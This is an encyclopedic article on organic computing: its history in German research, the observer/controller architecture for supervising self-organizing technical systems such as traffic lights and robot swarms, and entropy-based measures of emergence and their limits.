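# Organic computing: designing and controlling emergent behaviour in self-organizing technical systems

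## What organic computing is and the problem it set out to solve

Organic computing is a branch of systems engineering that a group of mostly German researchers founded in the early 2000s. It deals with technical systems whose many parts organize themselves during operation, within limits that people set. "Organic" here means lifelike. The researchers use ordinary silicon chips and software, but they take ideas from biology about how large numbers of simple parts can work together.

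In *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017) complained that the field still had no clear definition and supplied one. They define an organic system as a technical system with sensors and actuators that adapts by itself to the conditions around it and keeps improving its own usefulness as it adapts. It usually consists of many smaller systems of the same kind. One part does the productive work and another handles the adaptation, typically by machine learning, because the system will meet some conditions that nobody anticipated.

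### Moving decisions from design time to runtime

Engineers traditionally design from the top down. They begin with an abstract specification, refine it through several levels of description, and end with a model detailed enough to drive manufacture (Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz, 2004, *Organic Computing*). The aim is complete control over what the finished system does, which requires the developer to think through every state the system could enter. By 2004 the makers of cars, aircraft, telephone networks and factories were already finding this hard, and a single car contained about 100 electronic controllers.

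The remedy was to leave some decisions open until the system was operating (runtime), instead of making them all before it went into service (design time). Tomforde and colleagues summarized this in the motto "Move design-time decisions into runtime!"

Conventionally, an engineer sets the traffic lights along a main road by counting the cars, working out how long each light should stay green and fixing a plan. That plan stops fitting the traffic as soon as a lane closes or a football match ends. In *Organic traffic control*, Prothmann had the signal system revise its plans while the traffic was flowing, with neighbouring junctions coordinating to produce green waves (runs of green timed so that a column of cars gets through without stopping). But a system that can change its own plans can also try dangerous ones, and someone has to keep those from reaching the street. Müller-Schloer and colleagues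 gave the example of a learning controller that tries turning all four lights at a crossing green at once.

They listed other drawbacks too. A learning system makes mistakes, which safety-critical uses cannot tolerate. Learning is unproductive at first, so training can take a long time and reactions can be slow. A system that adapts to its surroundings also gives an attacker new ways to influence it. They called it unrealistic to expect the 100 controllers in a car to spontaneously organize themselves in any sensible way. They recommended opening up existing systems step by step, turning fixed settings into adjustable ones, giving the learning algorithm rules that the developers already knew to be useful, and placing higher-level components in control.

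If a system changes itself at runtime, modelling, testing and verification have to move to runtime as well. Engineers used to do this work before delivery, with time to spare, but now it has to happen under real-time and safety constraints. Tomforde and colleagues raised this as an open research problem.

### Self-organization and emergence

Self-organization is a process in which a system's own parts change its structure or order, with little or no outside control. Emergence is a result of local interactions, a system-wide pattern that nobody programmed into any part. The two often occur together, and people in the field sometimes treat them as the same thing.

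Müller-Schloer and colleagues defined an emergent property as one that cannot be obtained by simply adding up the properties of the parts. A car's weight is not emergent, since it is the sum of its components' weights. The resonant frequency of an electrical circuit is emergent, because neither the coil nor the capacitor has that frequency alone, and it appears only when an engineer connects them. This circuit is a much simpler case than the phenomena that interested the field, which usually involve large numbers of interacting individuals and no central control, as in an ant colony.

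Emergence can be welcome or unwelcome. Hartmut Schmeck, a Karlsruhe computer scientist who became the spokesperson of the main research programme, gave examples of both in the Universität Karlsruhe press release *Ameisen als Vorbild* ("Ants as a model", 2004). An ant colony can do things that no single ant can, whereas computer components that work on their own often show faults once engineers connect them. Schmeck wanted to find the rules by which many small parts combine, so that designers could recognize bad effects in advance and encourage good ones.

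Designers allow self-organization because they want behaviour they did not think of beforehand, but they also want guarantees about that behaviour. Müller-Schloer and colleagues called this a fundamental contradiction between top-down control and creative bottom-up behaviour, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to reconcile the two. In 2004, Müller-Schloer also asked hardware and software designers whether controlled emergence was possible. The proposed answer was a supervising layer, the observer/controller, which monitors the working system and intervenes when necessary.

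The goal was later called controlled self-organization. Schmeck (2008), in the talk *Organic Computing*, granted that this sounds like a contradiction, because a system is traditionally either self-organized or controlled. The two are easier to reconcile if autonomy comes in degrees. Tomforde and colleagues described a range from no outside control to only outside control, and rejected both ends. They wanted systems that settle local matters alone but that a human user can still control. Schmeck used "controllable" to mean only that people can observe the system's essential parameters and change its behaviour from outside.

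### Robustness is the end, self-organization a means

According to Tomforde and colleagues, among them Müller-Schloer, one of the field's founders, organic computing aims to make systems robust, meaning resistant to disturbances from inside or outside the system, including attacks. Self-organization and self-adaptation are only means to this end. They called it a misconception that the goal is to build self-organizing systems, though readers of this literature could easily conclude that it is.

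Organic systems are meant to return to acceptable performance sooner than conventional ones after something goes wrong. They are not inherently faster, and they do not inherently make better decisions. The relevant test of a self-organizing traffic controller is therefore how quickly traffic recovers after a disruption such as a lane closure, compared with a well-tuned fixed plan. If the controller only matches that plan on an ordinary morning, it has not failed, and even beating the plan then would not show that it recovers faster.

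Schmeck also distinguished robustness from flexibility, and adaptable systems from adaptive ones. Robustness is the ability to handle changed conditions while the goals stay the same, and flexibility is the ability to handle changes people make to the goals. A system is adaptable if outside control can restore acceptable performance after a disturbance, but adaptive only if it recovers without outside help.

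The means to robustness are the "self-" properties, which authors write as self-\* or self-x. The lists differ from one publication to the next, and so do the definitions. Tomforde and colleagues tried to settle them:

- Self-configuration is the adjustment by a system of its own parameters, such as the length of a green phase, in line with goals that people have set.
- Self-organization, in the narrower sense it has in this list, is a change of structure: which components belong to the system and how they connect.
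- Self-integration combines both when a system has to find its role among other systems and work properly as part of a larger whole.
- Self-management is the umbrella term for self-configuration, self-organization and possibly further mechanisms of the kind.
- Self-healing covers detecting, diagnosing and repairing failures.
- Self-protection is defence against attacks, and also against failures that cascade from one subsystem to the next.
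- Self-stabilization suppresses the unstable behaviour that can result from constant adaptation or from the influence of neighbouring systems.
- Self-improvement is a continuous search for better decisions than the ones the system has made so far. Many authors call it self-optimization, but a system with little time and limited knowledge often has to settle for a good-enough solution.
- Self-explanation means that the system can give the grounds for its decisions on request, and can call for human help, for instance when several objectives conflict.

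Unlike the rest, the last of these serves the people in charge more than the machine. Müller-Schloer and colleagues had already called for it in 2004. They argued that a developer responsible for a self-organizing system must keep some insight into it and some means of control, and said that an artificial neural network does not offer this.

### Two origins of one name

Two groups arrived at the name "organic computing" separately. Christoph von der Malsburg, who works on neural models of the brain, used it in a 1999 memorandum called "The Challenge of Organic Computing". Tomforde and colleagues cite this memorandum but date the engineering use of the term to a workshop in November 2002.

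Von der Malsburg and three co-editors produced the advance proceedings of a symposium held in Paderborn on 23 and 24 November 2001, "Organic Computing: Towards Structured Design of Processes". Participants were interested in joining neuroscience, molecular biology and software engineering. Some of the discussion was speculative. In *Some Ideas about Organic Computing*, Wiskott (2001) imagined replacing the chip with a lump of molecules and nanotubes that had no detailed layout. Its owners could not load a program into it, so they would have to configure it roughly, let it organize itself and then teach it. Wiskott called the text naive, but it raised the problem that later occupied the engineers. Wiskott thought people would not understand such a computer in detail and could judge its reliability only statistically, from test runs. They could at least have a conventional program monitor it.

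The November 2002 workshop was more practical. A special interest group for computer architecture within the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computer science society, held it to predict the important technical developments of the next five to ten years. The workshop led to a position paper, which the GI published in 2003 with the ITG, the information technology society of the German electrical engineers' association VDE. The VDE/ITG/GI position paper *Organic Computing* carries the names of 23 people from universities, companies and the societies themselves. It defines an organic computer as a self-organizing system that adapts dynamically to the needs of its environment, and describes it as self-configuring, self-optimizing, self-healing and self-protecting.

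Most of the paper describes what the working group expected computing to look like in 2010. Factory robots form temporary federations over spontaneous networks and redistribute the work when one of them fails or is overloaded. Shelves, goods and shopping trolleys exchange data, and the trolley guides the customer to the items still missing from the list. The group also expected a breakthrough in household robots within a few years. The paper gives much less attention to the unintended behaviour of these interacting devices than to their convenience. The conflict between control and emergence became central the year after the paper appeared, when Müller-Schloer, from the engineering side, wrote jointly with von der Malsburg and Würtz, from the other.

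Those three also explained what they meant by "organic". Their computers would use conventional silicon technology for the time being, and the term did not refer to DNA-based computers, although they allowed that such machines might eventually be included. Tomforde and colleagues later added that "organic" echoes "organization", which suits a field concerned with how to organize systems made of other systems. Schmeck did not want the field reduced to "biologically inspired computing", but he also thought the ambition on von der Malsburg's side, a new branch of science explaining the organization of life from molecules to societies, went far beyond what the engineers were claiming.

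### Priority programme 1183

The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded most of the early work. Its priority programme 1183, "Organic Computing", ran from 2005 to 2011. According to the programme description, *SPP 1183*, the mission was to tame complexity in technical systems by giving them suitable degrees of freedom for self-organized behaviour. The DFG asked for two kinds of research. Some projects would study emergent behaviour and look for methods to steer systems towards desired emergence and to detect and prevent unwanted emergence. Others would develop the technology, including a "toolbox" of concepts, methods and software for building organic systems.

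The projects varied widely. Müller-Schloer and Schmeck led one on traffic lights and another on observing and controlling collections of cooperating systems. Other groups worked on fault-tolerant robots, vehicles that coordinate as a swarm, and the formal verification of organic applications. The Universität Jena press release *Wenn Computer menscheln und sich selbst organisieren sollen* (2005) describes two of the stranger projects. Dietmar Fey was designing an optical sensor whose pixels leave signals for one another, much as ants leave scent trails, so that together they can follow an object and measure its edges. Peter Dittrich wanted to write programs as sets of simulated molecules and reaction rules instead of sequences of instructions.

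Accounts of the programme's size differ slightly. In August 2004 Universität Karlsruhe reported that the DFG had approved up to six years and granted 1.4 million euros a year for the first two. In 2008 Schmeck gave figures of 18 projects and about 2 million euros a year, and the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Seminal Projects* gives a total of about 12 million euros for 18 projects. These sums are compatible, since six years at 2 million make 12 million. If the first two years stayed at 1.4 million, the other four must have averaged about 2.3 million. The number of projects is less certain. Universität Jena counted 19 at the start, and the DFG lists 21 for the whole term, including one that coordinated the programme. Eighteen is probably the number of research projects under way at any one time.

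The programme had three phases of two years each. According to Tomforde and colleagues, researchers planned to spend the first phase understanding self-organization, agreeing on terms and finding ways to measure the main properties. In the second they would work out how to build organic systems and assemble the toolbox, and in the third they would apply the results in technical systems. The work did not follow this plan exactly. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, in its record of the field's milestones, describes the third phase in almost the same words as the second, as work on generic architectures and tools, with controlled self-organization added to the named topics. Tomforde and colleagues say that the three steps were the initial plan and that the underlying research was still going on in 2017.

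*Special Issue on Organic Computing* (Würtz, Bellman, Schmeck and colleagues, 2010) introduces a journal issue that shows how far the field had got towards the end of the programme. The three papers accepted, out of eight submitted, covered measuring autonomy and self-organization, cars that exchange data to ease motorway jams, and structures that assemble themselves. None went beyond computer simulation. The editors took this as a sign that the methods were "still in their infancy" and had yet to be proven in the real world, though they added that some practical application had followed since the papers were submitted.

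## Building the observer and the controller

Müller-Schloer proposed the supervising layer in 2004, and Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006) gave it a standard form in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*. Their generic design specifies the necessary parts and connections but lets designers fill them in differently for robots, traffic lights or power plants. Richter (2009) describes this design part by part in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, a dissertation written under Schmeck in Karlsruhe.

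The bottom layer, called the system under observation and control (SuOC), does the productive work. It is usually a collection of agents, programs or machines that follow local rules and interact. Above it, an observer condenses data about the agents into a short description of the whole. A controller, also above the SuOC, compares this description with goals that people have set and acts on the SuOC if necessary. The cycle then repeats. IBM's autonomic computing initiative had a similar loop, which Richter names as an inspiration.

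### From raw data to a description of the situation

Suppose the SuOC is a group of mobile robots that tend to crowd together and block one another. The observer's monitor samples every robot's position at a set rate, along with any data about the system as a whole. A log file stores the measurements from every cycle. The pre-processor calculates quantities that the sensors do not measure directly, such as a robot's velocity from its successive positions, and discards data that later steps do not need.

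Crowding is a property of the group, so the next part, the data analyser, has to reduce many positions to a few numbers that describe crowding. Its detectors might search for clusters, compute averages or calculate an entropy indicator of how ordered the positions are.

The predictor estimates how these numbers will develop. Interventions take time to work, so a controller that waits until the robots have formed a cluster acts too late. A forecast can also show early whether an intervention is succeeding. The predictor may use simple extrapolation or a full simulation of the SuOC, but Richter argues that it should at least beat the crudest guess, that the next value will equal the last one. Researchers also compare predictors with another crude guess, that the value will change by as much as it did last time. If a crowding indicator has just risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the first guess is 0.3 and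 the second is 0.4.

Finally, the aggregator collects the results, smooths out noise and passes current and recent values to the controller. Richter calls these values the situation parameters, or the system's fingerprint.

A model of observation determines which attributes the monitor samples, how often it samples them, and which detectors and prediction methods the observer applies. The controller can change this model during operation, for instance while the system is starting up. These choices matter because a central observer of a large system cannot record everything. It may have too few sensors, too little bandwidth or computing power, or not enough energy to collect the data. The observer can then record less detail, watch only part of the system or sample less often, but each of these can hide a problem, as when an average over the whole floor conceals a cluster in one corner.

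Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, show how much depends on this selection. They worked with a simulated neighbourhood grid in which agents manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and exchange messages so that the neighbourhood uses as much of its own electricity as possible. An attacker falsifies the power values in some of the messages. The researchers gave a neural network four levels of information with which to detect the attack:

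- the sending agent and the time of each message;
- message delays and the current volume of traffic as well;
- the contents of the messages as well;
- the technical limits of each agent's own equipment as well.

Detection was unreliable wherever the researchers placed the observers, but it became satisfactory when the observers could read the contents of the messages. Better engineering may not be enough to close this gap, because privacy rules and regulation can prevent a central observer from reading the messages.

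### From the description to an action

The controller needs the observer's description, a goal and a list of the SuOC's adjustable settings. The user or developer supplies the goal as an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. Designers fix the list of settings in advance.

The core of the controller is a table of rules, which Richter calls the mapping. Each rule links a condition C to an action A and has a fitness value F, a rating of how well the action has worked. The action selector finds the rules that fit the current situation and sends the best-rated action to the SuOC. This loop is fast because it only applies existing rules.

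A slower loop updates the ratings. It records the situation and the action, waits for a fixed delay Δt, measures the new situation and adjusts F accordingly. If the robots need 30 seconds to spread out, measuring after two seconds would make a good rule look useless. The controller might also repeat the action because the robots were still crowded together, and end up scattering them much too far. To avoid this overcontrol, the controller has to keep track of its recent responses and wait for them to take effect. But during a longer wait, a bad action stays in force for longer and the surroundings have more time to change, which makes it harder to judge the action by its result. Designers have to choose Δt to balance overcontrol against late reaction.

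If no rule fits, an adaptation module creates a new one and tests it in a simulation model, if one is available, before using it on the real system. Richter places the table and its ratings in level 1 of the controller and the adaptation module in level 2. Designers can leave out level 2. A controller with only a fixed table and an action selector will work, but it cannot adapt by itself or respond when people change the goals.

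Situations rarely repeat exactly, so the controller also needs a measure of how similar two of them are. Tomforde, Hähner and Müller-Schloer (2013), in *Incremental Design of Organic Computing Systems*, worked one out for mobile radio devices that relay broadcasts to one another without a fixed network. Each device counts its neighbours in six rings, the outermost with a radius of 500 metres. The innermost ring, with a radius of 50 metres, is undivided, and the others have 4, 8, 16, 32 and 32 sectors, which makes 93 counts. To compare situations A and B, the controller first allows for rotation and reflection and then calculates

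d(A, B) = Σ (A<sub>r,s</sub> − B<sub>r,s</sub>)² / r

where A<sub>r,s</sub> is the number of neighbours in sector s of the ring with radius r. One extra neighbour within 50 metres adds 1/50 to the distance, and one in the outermost ring adds 1/500, so the closest neighbours count ten times as much as the farthest. The controller then applies the settings from the most similar situation it has a rule for, such as how long to wait before relaying a message.

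Rating those settings was harder because the researchers cared about the share of messages delivered and the delivery time, which no single device can measure for the whole network. They instead used the number of messages a device receives divided by the number it forwards. This ratio rewards devices for avoiding needless relaying. But a device could also score well by not forwarding messages that a distant neighbour depended on, and its controller would have no data with which to detect the mistake.

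### What an intervention is for and what it can change

Richter gives the controller three possible aims. It can produce a desired collective behaviour, disrupt an unwanted one as quickly and efficiently as possible, or construct the system so that the unwanted behaviour cannot develop. With the robots, this could mean guiding them to spread out evenly, breaking up a cluster that has formed, or enforcing a minimum distance between them so that clusters cannot form.

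Designers can only rule out behaviour that they have thought of, so prevention may not be the safest of these options. It can also rule out useful behaviour. For example, a rule that robots must keep a minimum distance apart would stop two of them from carrying a load together.

The controller can pursue any of these aims by changing the agents' local rules, the structure of their interactions or their environment. Schmeck gave examples of each in the 2008 talk. Changing local rules includes updating an agent's software or giving it new objectives. This is the most direct method, but it requires access to the agents' internals.

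Changing the structure means changing which agents exchange messages, or how many agents there are. Because agents act on information from their neighbours, changing their neighbours can alter the collective result even if every local rule stays the same. Frost and Nieße reviewed what controllers do in agent-based energy systems and found three main actions: isolating compromised equipment, adapting the network to the state of the system, and giving an agent's tasks to another agent. They point out that isolation also changes the network, so two of the three actions are changes to the structure.

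Setting a speed limit is an example of changing the environment. This works only if the controller can make the change and the agents can sense and respond to it. Richter also found it hard to say where the environment of a SuOC begins and ends, and suggested treating some of the actuators as part of the controller. *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures* (Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer, 2008) cites a robot swarm in which the controller prevented clustering indirectly, by changing the robots' surroundings.

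### When to intervene, and what happens if the supervisor fails

The controller should intervene only when necessary, for example when an indicator leaves its intended range. Richter argues that organic computing is meant to guide a working system with minimal effort, whereas hard interventions abort and reset it. Constantly correcting the agents would also take away the freedom that designers deliberately gave them.

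This rule depends on choosing an indicator that responds to the fault. Frost and Nieße took the highest and lowest values from normal operation as the limits of the acceptable range. In their test of a central controller, the time the agents needed to find a solution stayed within its range throughout the attack, so a controller that watched only this indicator would never have intervened. Even a good indicator may cross its limit too late for the controller to prevent damage. Acting on a forecast gains time, but a wrong forecast leads to an unnecessary intervention.

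The SuOC should also keep running if the observer and controller stop. *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, 2015) explains this with a heating system. In a conventional control loop, one part smooths the temperature readings and another compares them with the target and switches the heater. If either part fails, nothing controls the heater. In the organic version, the SuOC reads the sensors and runs the heater itself, while the observer and controller above it only adjust how it does so. If they fail, the heating still works, though less well.

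How much worse the SuOC performs without an observer and controller depends on what the designers have built into it. Cakar and colleagues simulated a crossing without traffic lights, where one stream of cars drives north and the other east. The cars follow their own rules to prevent collisions. A car moves forward if the way is free. If it is not, the car tries to overtake on the right, then on the left, and stops if it can do neither. The SuOC kept running without an observer or controller, and the cars did not crash. But they blocked one another in the middle of the crossing, in the worst case for the whole simulation, which made the system largely useless.

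Conditions that must always hold, such as never giving all sides of a junction a green light at once, therefore belong in the SuOC. Kantert and colleagues concede that good behaviour cannot be proven for organic systems in general, because these systems have no fixed control law to analyse. This is another reason basic safety should not depend on the learning part.

### One supervisor, many, or several levels

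Designers can place one observer and controller over the whole system (central), give each agent its own pair (distributed), or combine local pairs with higher-level ones (multi-level or hierarchical). Some authors use "decentralized" for local controllers that do not communicate and "distributed" only for those that do.

A central supervisor has data from the whole system and gives people one place to intervene. Richter chose this variant for the dissertation's experiments because people must always be able to take control if something unanticipated emerges. But a central supervisor has limited memory and computing power, so it cannot direct each agent individually as the system grows. If it fails, the SuOC may keep running but loses all supervision, whereas in a distributed system the other local controllers carry on when one fails.

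Cakar and colleagues compared distributed and central versions of the observer and controller at their simulated crossing. In the distributed version, each car's observer registers only the cars right next to it, and its controller stops the car if a conflicting neighbour has waited longer. In the central version, the observer adds up the waiting times in each stream, and the controller lets one stream through and holds back the other.

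| | Central | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars through the crossing in 10,000 time steps, without disturbances | 3,821 | 3,570 |
| Time from observation to signal | 28.51 ms | 14.43 ms |
| Data exchanged per time step | 261 Kb | 923 Kb |

Central control let through 7% more cars under these simple conditions. The researchers then made the crossing harder by having 10 to 40% of the cars turn, having 10 to 40% stop temporarily, or adding oncoming traffic that did not cooperate. Distributed control did better under these conditions. This surprised the researchers, who had expected central control, with its view of everything, to do at least as well.

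The likely reason is that the central controller ranked whole streams of cars. Once cars were turning inside the crossing, conflicts arose between individual cars, and the controller had no rule for those. The experiment therefore compares coarse rules with fine ones as much as central control with distributed control. A central controller that ranked individual cars might have kept its lead, but it would have needed more computing power and been harder to scale.

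The distributed version exchanged three and a half times as much data as the central one, because each car reports to every neighbouring observer instead of to one central observer. This complicates the usual argument that central supervision needs too much bandwidth, although a central observer has to receive all the data itself and can become a bottleneck.

Cakar and colleagues proposed combining the two, so that a central controller would command the cars directly in simple conditions and leave decisions to the local controllers in complex ones. This requires still more communication, and they left open how the system should recognize when to switch. *A Bio-Inspired Self-configuring Observer/Controller for Organic Computing Systems* takes up the same idea with a system that automatically selects a suitable variant for its environment.

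The main argument for several levels is that they reduce the number of states a higher controller must deal with. If ten junctions each have eight possible signal plans, together they have 8¹⁰ configurations, or about a billion. If each junction has its own controller and a higher controller only tells it whether to favour the main road or the side road, the higher controller chooses among 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Schmeck measured this reduction by the logarithm of the number of configurations, which in base 2 falls from 30 to 10 in this example. Richter compared the arrangement to a company whose top managers do not deal with low-level decisions.

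Observers at different levels can also have different access to information. For their energy system, Frost and Nieße proposed a central observer that monitors the pattern of communication without reading messages, and local observers that do read them. A local controller that detects a compromised agent warns its neighbours and the central controller. The central controller then works out a new communication network without that agent and reassigns the agent's tasks. Local controllers often have too little information to do this. However, controllers at both levels may respond to the same fault, so overcontrol is possible even if each waits for its own actions to take effect.

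### Handing over control in stages

Tomforde, Hähner and Müller-Schloer thought it could be dangerous to give such a system full autonomy at once. In their design process, engineers first decide what the observer may measure and which settings the controller may change, and build the interfaces for both. The SuOC can otherwise remain a black box, since the controller does not need to know what the settings mean. They suggested it might be worth building all new systems this way, even if nobody ever adds the supervising layer.

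Engineers who add a controller start by collecting data and analysing them offline. In the next stage, called assistance mode, the controller suggests actions and a person must approve each one. The controller then acts by itself, while a log of situations and actions allows engineers to trace wrong decisions. The system runs unsupervised only after these three stages.

Assistance mode lets people find bad rules before the rules do harm, but only where a person has time to respond. Nobody could approve signals that have to reach a car within 14 milliseconds, so engineers would have to check the rules for such a system in simulation or from logs. Once a system runs unsupervised, people influence it mainly through its goals, which they can still change while it runs.

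## Measuring emergence and self-organization

The observer has to give the controller numerical measures of collective behaviour. Without them, the controller cannot detect whether crowding on a factory floor is getting worse, and engineers cannot compare control strategies. Richter set four requirements for a measure of emergence. It should not depend on the size of the system, so that engineers can add robots and still compare results. It should have a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1. The observer must be able to calculate it while the system runs. A higher value must mean more emergence, although 0.4 need not mean twice as much as 0.2.

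Moez Mnif and Christian Müller-Schloer proposed organic computing's own measure of emergence in 2006. They treated emergence as order that a system produces by itself, and measured order with entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to state the value of an attribute, such as a robot's position. Stating the position takes many bits if the robots are scattered evenly over the floor and none if they all stand in the same spot.

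### The procedure

1. Choose an attribute that every element of the system has and that takes a limited number of values, such as colour or grid column.
2. Record the value for each element.
3. Draw up a histogram. Dividing each count by the number of elements gives the relative frequency p<sub>j</sub> of each value.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = Σ p<sub>j</sub> log₂(1/p<sub>j</sub>).
5. Subtract it from the highest entropy the attribute could have. This gives the emergence, E = H<sub>max</sub> − H. Dividing by the maximum gives the relative emergence, e = (H<sub>max</sub> − H)/H<sub>max</sub>, which lies between 0 and 1.

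Entropy is highest when all the values are equally common. For an attribute with k possible values, H<sub>max</sub> is log₂ k.

Richter illustrates the calculation with nine balls, each red or green. With two colours, H<sub>max</sub> is 1 bit. If five balls are one colour and four are the other, H is 0.991 bits and e is about 0.01, the lowest possible value because nine balls cannot be divided equally. If eight balls are one colour and one is the other, H is 0.503 bits and e is about 0.50. If all nine are the same colour, H is 0 and e is 1.

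The observer repeats the calculation for each attribute, such as the x-coordinate, the y-coordinate and the direction of travel. The resulting list of values is the system's fingerprint, which distinguishes different kinds of order. For example, nine balls in a neat square are orderly in position even if their colours are thoroughly mixed.

Emergence (E) was first defined as the difference between the entropy at the start of a process and the entropy at the end. The final formula replaces the starting value with H<sub>max</sub>, the maximum possible entropy, so the observer no longer needs to know when the process began. But E now measures how much order there is at one moment instead of how much has developed, so a system that starts out ordered has a high E before it has organized anything.

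Chance produces some order too. Forty robots placed at random on a floor with 30 columns will share some columns and leave others empty, so they score about 0.12 on average. With 400 robots, the average falls to about 0.01. The measure therefore does not quite meet Richter's requirement that it be independent of system size, and a threshold that suits a large group could cause constant false alarms in a small one.

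### What the entropy measure misses

The result depends on which attributes the designer chooses. If the robots start turning in unison and the designer has not included their direction of travel, the fingerprint will not change. For this reason, Goller (2024) classed the measure as requiring expert knowledge of the system in *A Measurement Framework for the Assessment of Self-Adaptation and Self-Organisation*.

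*Self-Organizing Systems* (2024) also points out that the entropy of the same system can rise or fall depending on how finely an observer divides its states. Suppose ten robots move around a hall with two quarters in its left half and two in its right. Five start in one left quarter and five in one right quarter. Three then cross from right to left, and the robots in each half spread out over both of its quarters. Entropy falls if the observer counts robots by half but rises if the observer counts them by quarter.

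| Robots in each quarter (left, left, right, right) | e, counting by quarter | e, counting by half |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Observers can correctly calculate either that order has collapsed, if they count by quarter, or that it has emerged, if they count by half.

The standard example of the observer's influence is an older one from the cybernetician Stafford Beer, about ice cream thawing at room temperature. According to *Self-Organizing Systems*, the ice cream is disorganizing itself physically, because its entropy rises, but organizing itself functionally, because it approaches a pleasant temperature and consistency for eating. Richter instead says that the ice cream loses its icy structure but becomes more ordered physically as it reaches equilibrium with the room. That version fits badly with an entropy measure, since equilibrium is the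 state of highest entropy.

Researchers also disagree about which way the scale should run. *Self-Organizing Systems* equates high entropy with emergence and low entropy with self-organization, which makes them opposites. An emergence score near 1 would then describe robots scattered at random, whereas in organic computing it describes robots in a heap. Published values therefore can't be compared without checking which convention they use.

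Even with the attribute, the level of detail and the convention settled, very different situations can have the same value. Richter showed this with five agents on a grid of three by three cells. Two arrangements of this kind are a plus sign and an L:

| | Plus sign | L |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | ○ ● ○ | ● ● ● |
| Middle row | ● ● ● | ● ○ ○ |
| Bottom row | ○ ● ○ | ● ○ ○ |

The plus sign and the L each have three agents in one row and one in each of the other two rows, and the same is true of their columns. So e is about 0.14 on both axes for both shapes, although the plus sign is a tight cluster and the L runs along two walls. The histogram records how many agents share each value, but not which values are adjacent. On a floor with 30 columns, 40 robots split evenly between columns 1 and 2 get the same horizontal score as 40 split evenly between columns 1 and 30.

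Measures that use distance avoid this problem. Richter lists one such measure, the compactness of a cluster, which is the average distance of its members from their common centre. It is 0.8 cells for the plus sign and about 1.07 for the L. But compactness only describes clustering, whereas the entropy formula works for any attribute that an observer can count.

The fingerprint also treats each attribute separately, so it misses order that consists in a relationship between attributes. Suppose 30 robots stand along the diagonal of a 30-by-30 grid, with one in every row and one in every column. Both position scores are 0, the value for complete disorder, although the robots form a perfect line. Information theory has a standard quantity for such relationships, which Prokopenko, Boschetti and Ryan, in *An Information-Theoretic Primer on Complexity, Self-Organisation and Emergence*, define as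 the mutual information

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two attributes taken together. It is the amount that knowing one attribute reveals about the other. For the robots on the diagonal it is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, because a robot's column tells you exactly which row it is in.

Estimating mutual information takes far more data than a single snapshot provides. The grid has 900 cells and only 30 robots. If no two robots share a cell, their joint entropy is log₂ 30 in any arrangement, and a random scatter typically has about 3.3 bits of mutual information. To tell the line from the scatter reliably, the observer would have to combine many snapshots or use a coarser grid.

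For organic computing, the most serious gap in the formula is that it does not account for where the order comes from. According to Richter, order is necessary for emergence but not sufficient, because it must also have developed without outside intervention. Yet robots that form a queue by themselves score the same as robots that an operator has parked in a row. In a system with a controller, the controller's interventions also change the entropy, so a high score could result from the supervision.

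These faults matter less when designers know what kind of disorder or clustering to expect. Richter still used the measure to control a simulated flock of chickens, because the birds' attraction to one another made most of the misleading arrangements unlikely.

### Comparing the system with a reference

Many attributes, such as speed, vary continuously. To draw a histogram, the designer has to divide the range into intervals, and slightly shifting a boundary can change the entropy. Fisch, Janicke and colleagues refined the measure for such attributes in *Quantitative Emergence* (2010). According to Goller, they estimated each attribute's probability distribution and compared distributions using divergence measures, which express how far apart two distributions are.

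The best-known of these is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For an attribute with separate values it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p<sub>j</sub> log₂(p<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub>)

and for a continuous one an integral replaces the sum. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The original measure is a special case of this. If q is the even distribution, in which every value has probability 1/k, the formula reduces to log₂ k − H, which is E. Mnif and Müller-Schloer were in effect measuring the distance from complete disorder. With a divergence measure, designers can instead choose another reference, such as the distribution of speeds on a normal day. This is often more useful for control, since a healthy system may be far from random and a fault may make it more or less orderly.

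The drawback is that the number no longer shows whether the system has become more or less ordered. In the nine-ball example, the divergence of the earlier distribution from the later one is 0.51 bits when the split changes from 5/4 to 8/1, and 0.38 bits for the reverse change. These values differ only because the formula is not symmetric. Researchers often average the divergences in the two directions, which gives 0.45 bits for both changes, so a gain in order and the corresponding loss have the same score.

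### Measuring self-organization through communication

A measure of order cannot show whether the parts of a system are reorganizing themselves. In *Measuring Self-Organisation in Distributed Systems by External Observation*, Kantert, Mueller-Schloer and Tomforde (2015) described self-organization as a partly autonomous process that returns a system to its target states after a disturbance. They looked for it in the connections between agents, which an outside observer can see without knowing how the agents work.

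One method represents the same agents as nodes in three networks. The first contains every possible communication link, the second contains the links that agents used during a given period, and the third contains only stable relationships, such as those agreed in a negotiation. The measure compares the first network with one of the other two by counting the links that appear in only one of the pair and dividing by the number of agents. For example, five agents have ten possible links, so if they use four of them, the result is (10 − 4)/5 = 1.2.

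In *Measuring Self-Organisation Processes in Smart Camera Networks*, Rudolph, Jaenen and colleagues (2016) tried this measure on cameras that coordinate with one another. They calculated it at startup, during disturbances and after recovery, and could quantify the reorganization. But they had to know when each disturbance began and ended to divide up the run. The study is therefore evidence that the measure responds to a known reorganization, but not that an observer could use it to discover an unknown one.

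The formula's comparison amounts to counting unused links, because every link that agents use is also a possible link. If every camera replaces its partners with the same number of new ones, the result stays the same even though the whole structure has changed. The maximum also grows with the system, from 2 for five agents to 24.5 for fifty, which makes it hard to compare networks of different sizes.

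In *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime* (2017), Tomforde, Kantert and Sick raised different objections. The observer has to understand the messages well enough to tell which concern the system's organization. The method also assumes that agents send no superfluous messages and that their relationships are stable. It records only whether a link is present, not its direction or frequency.

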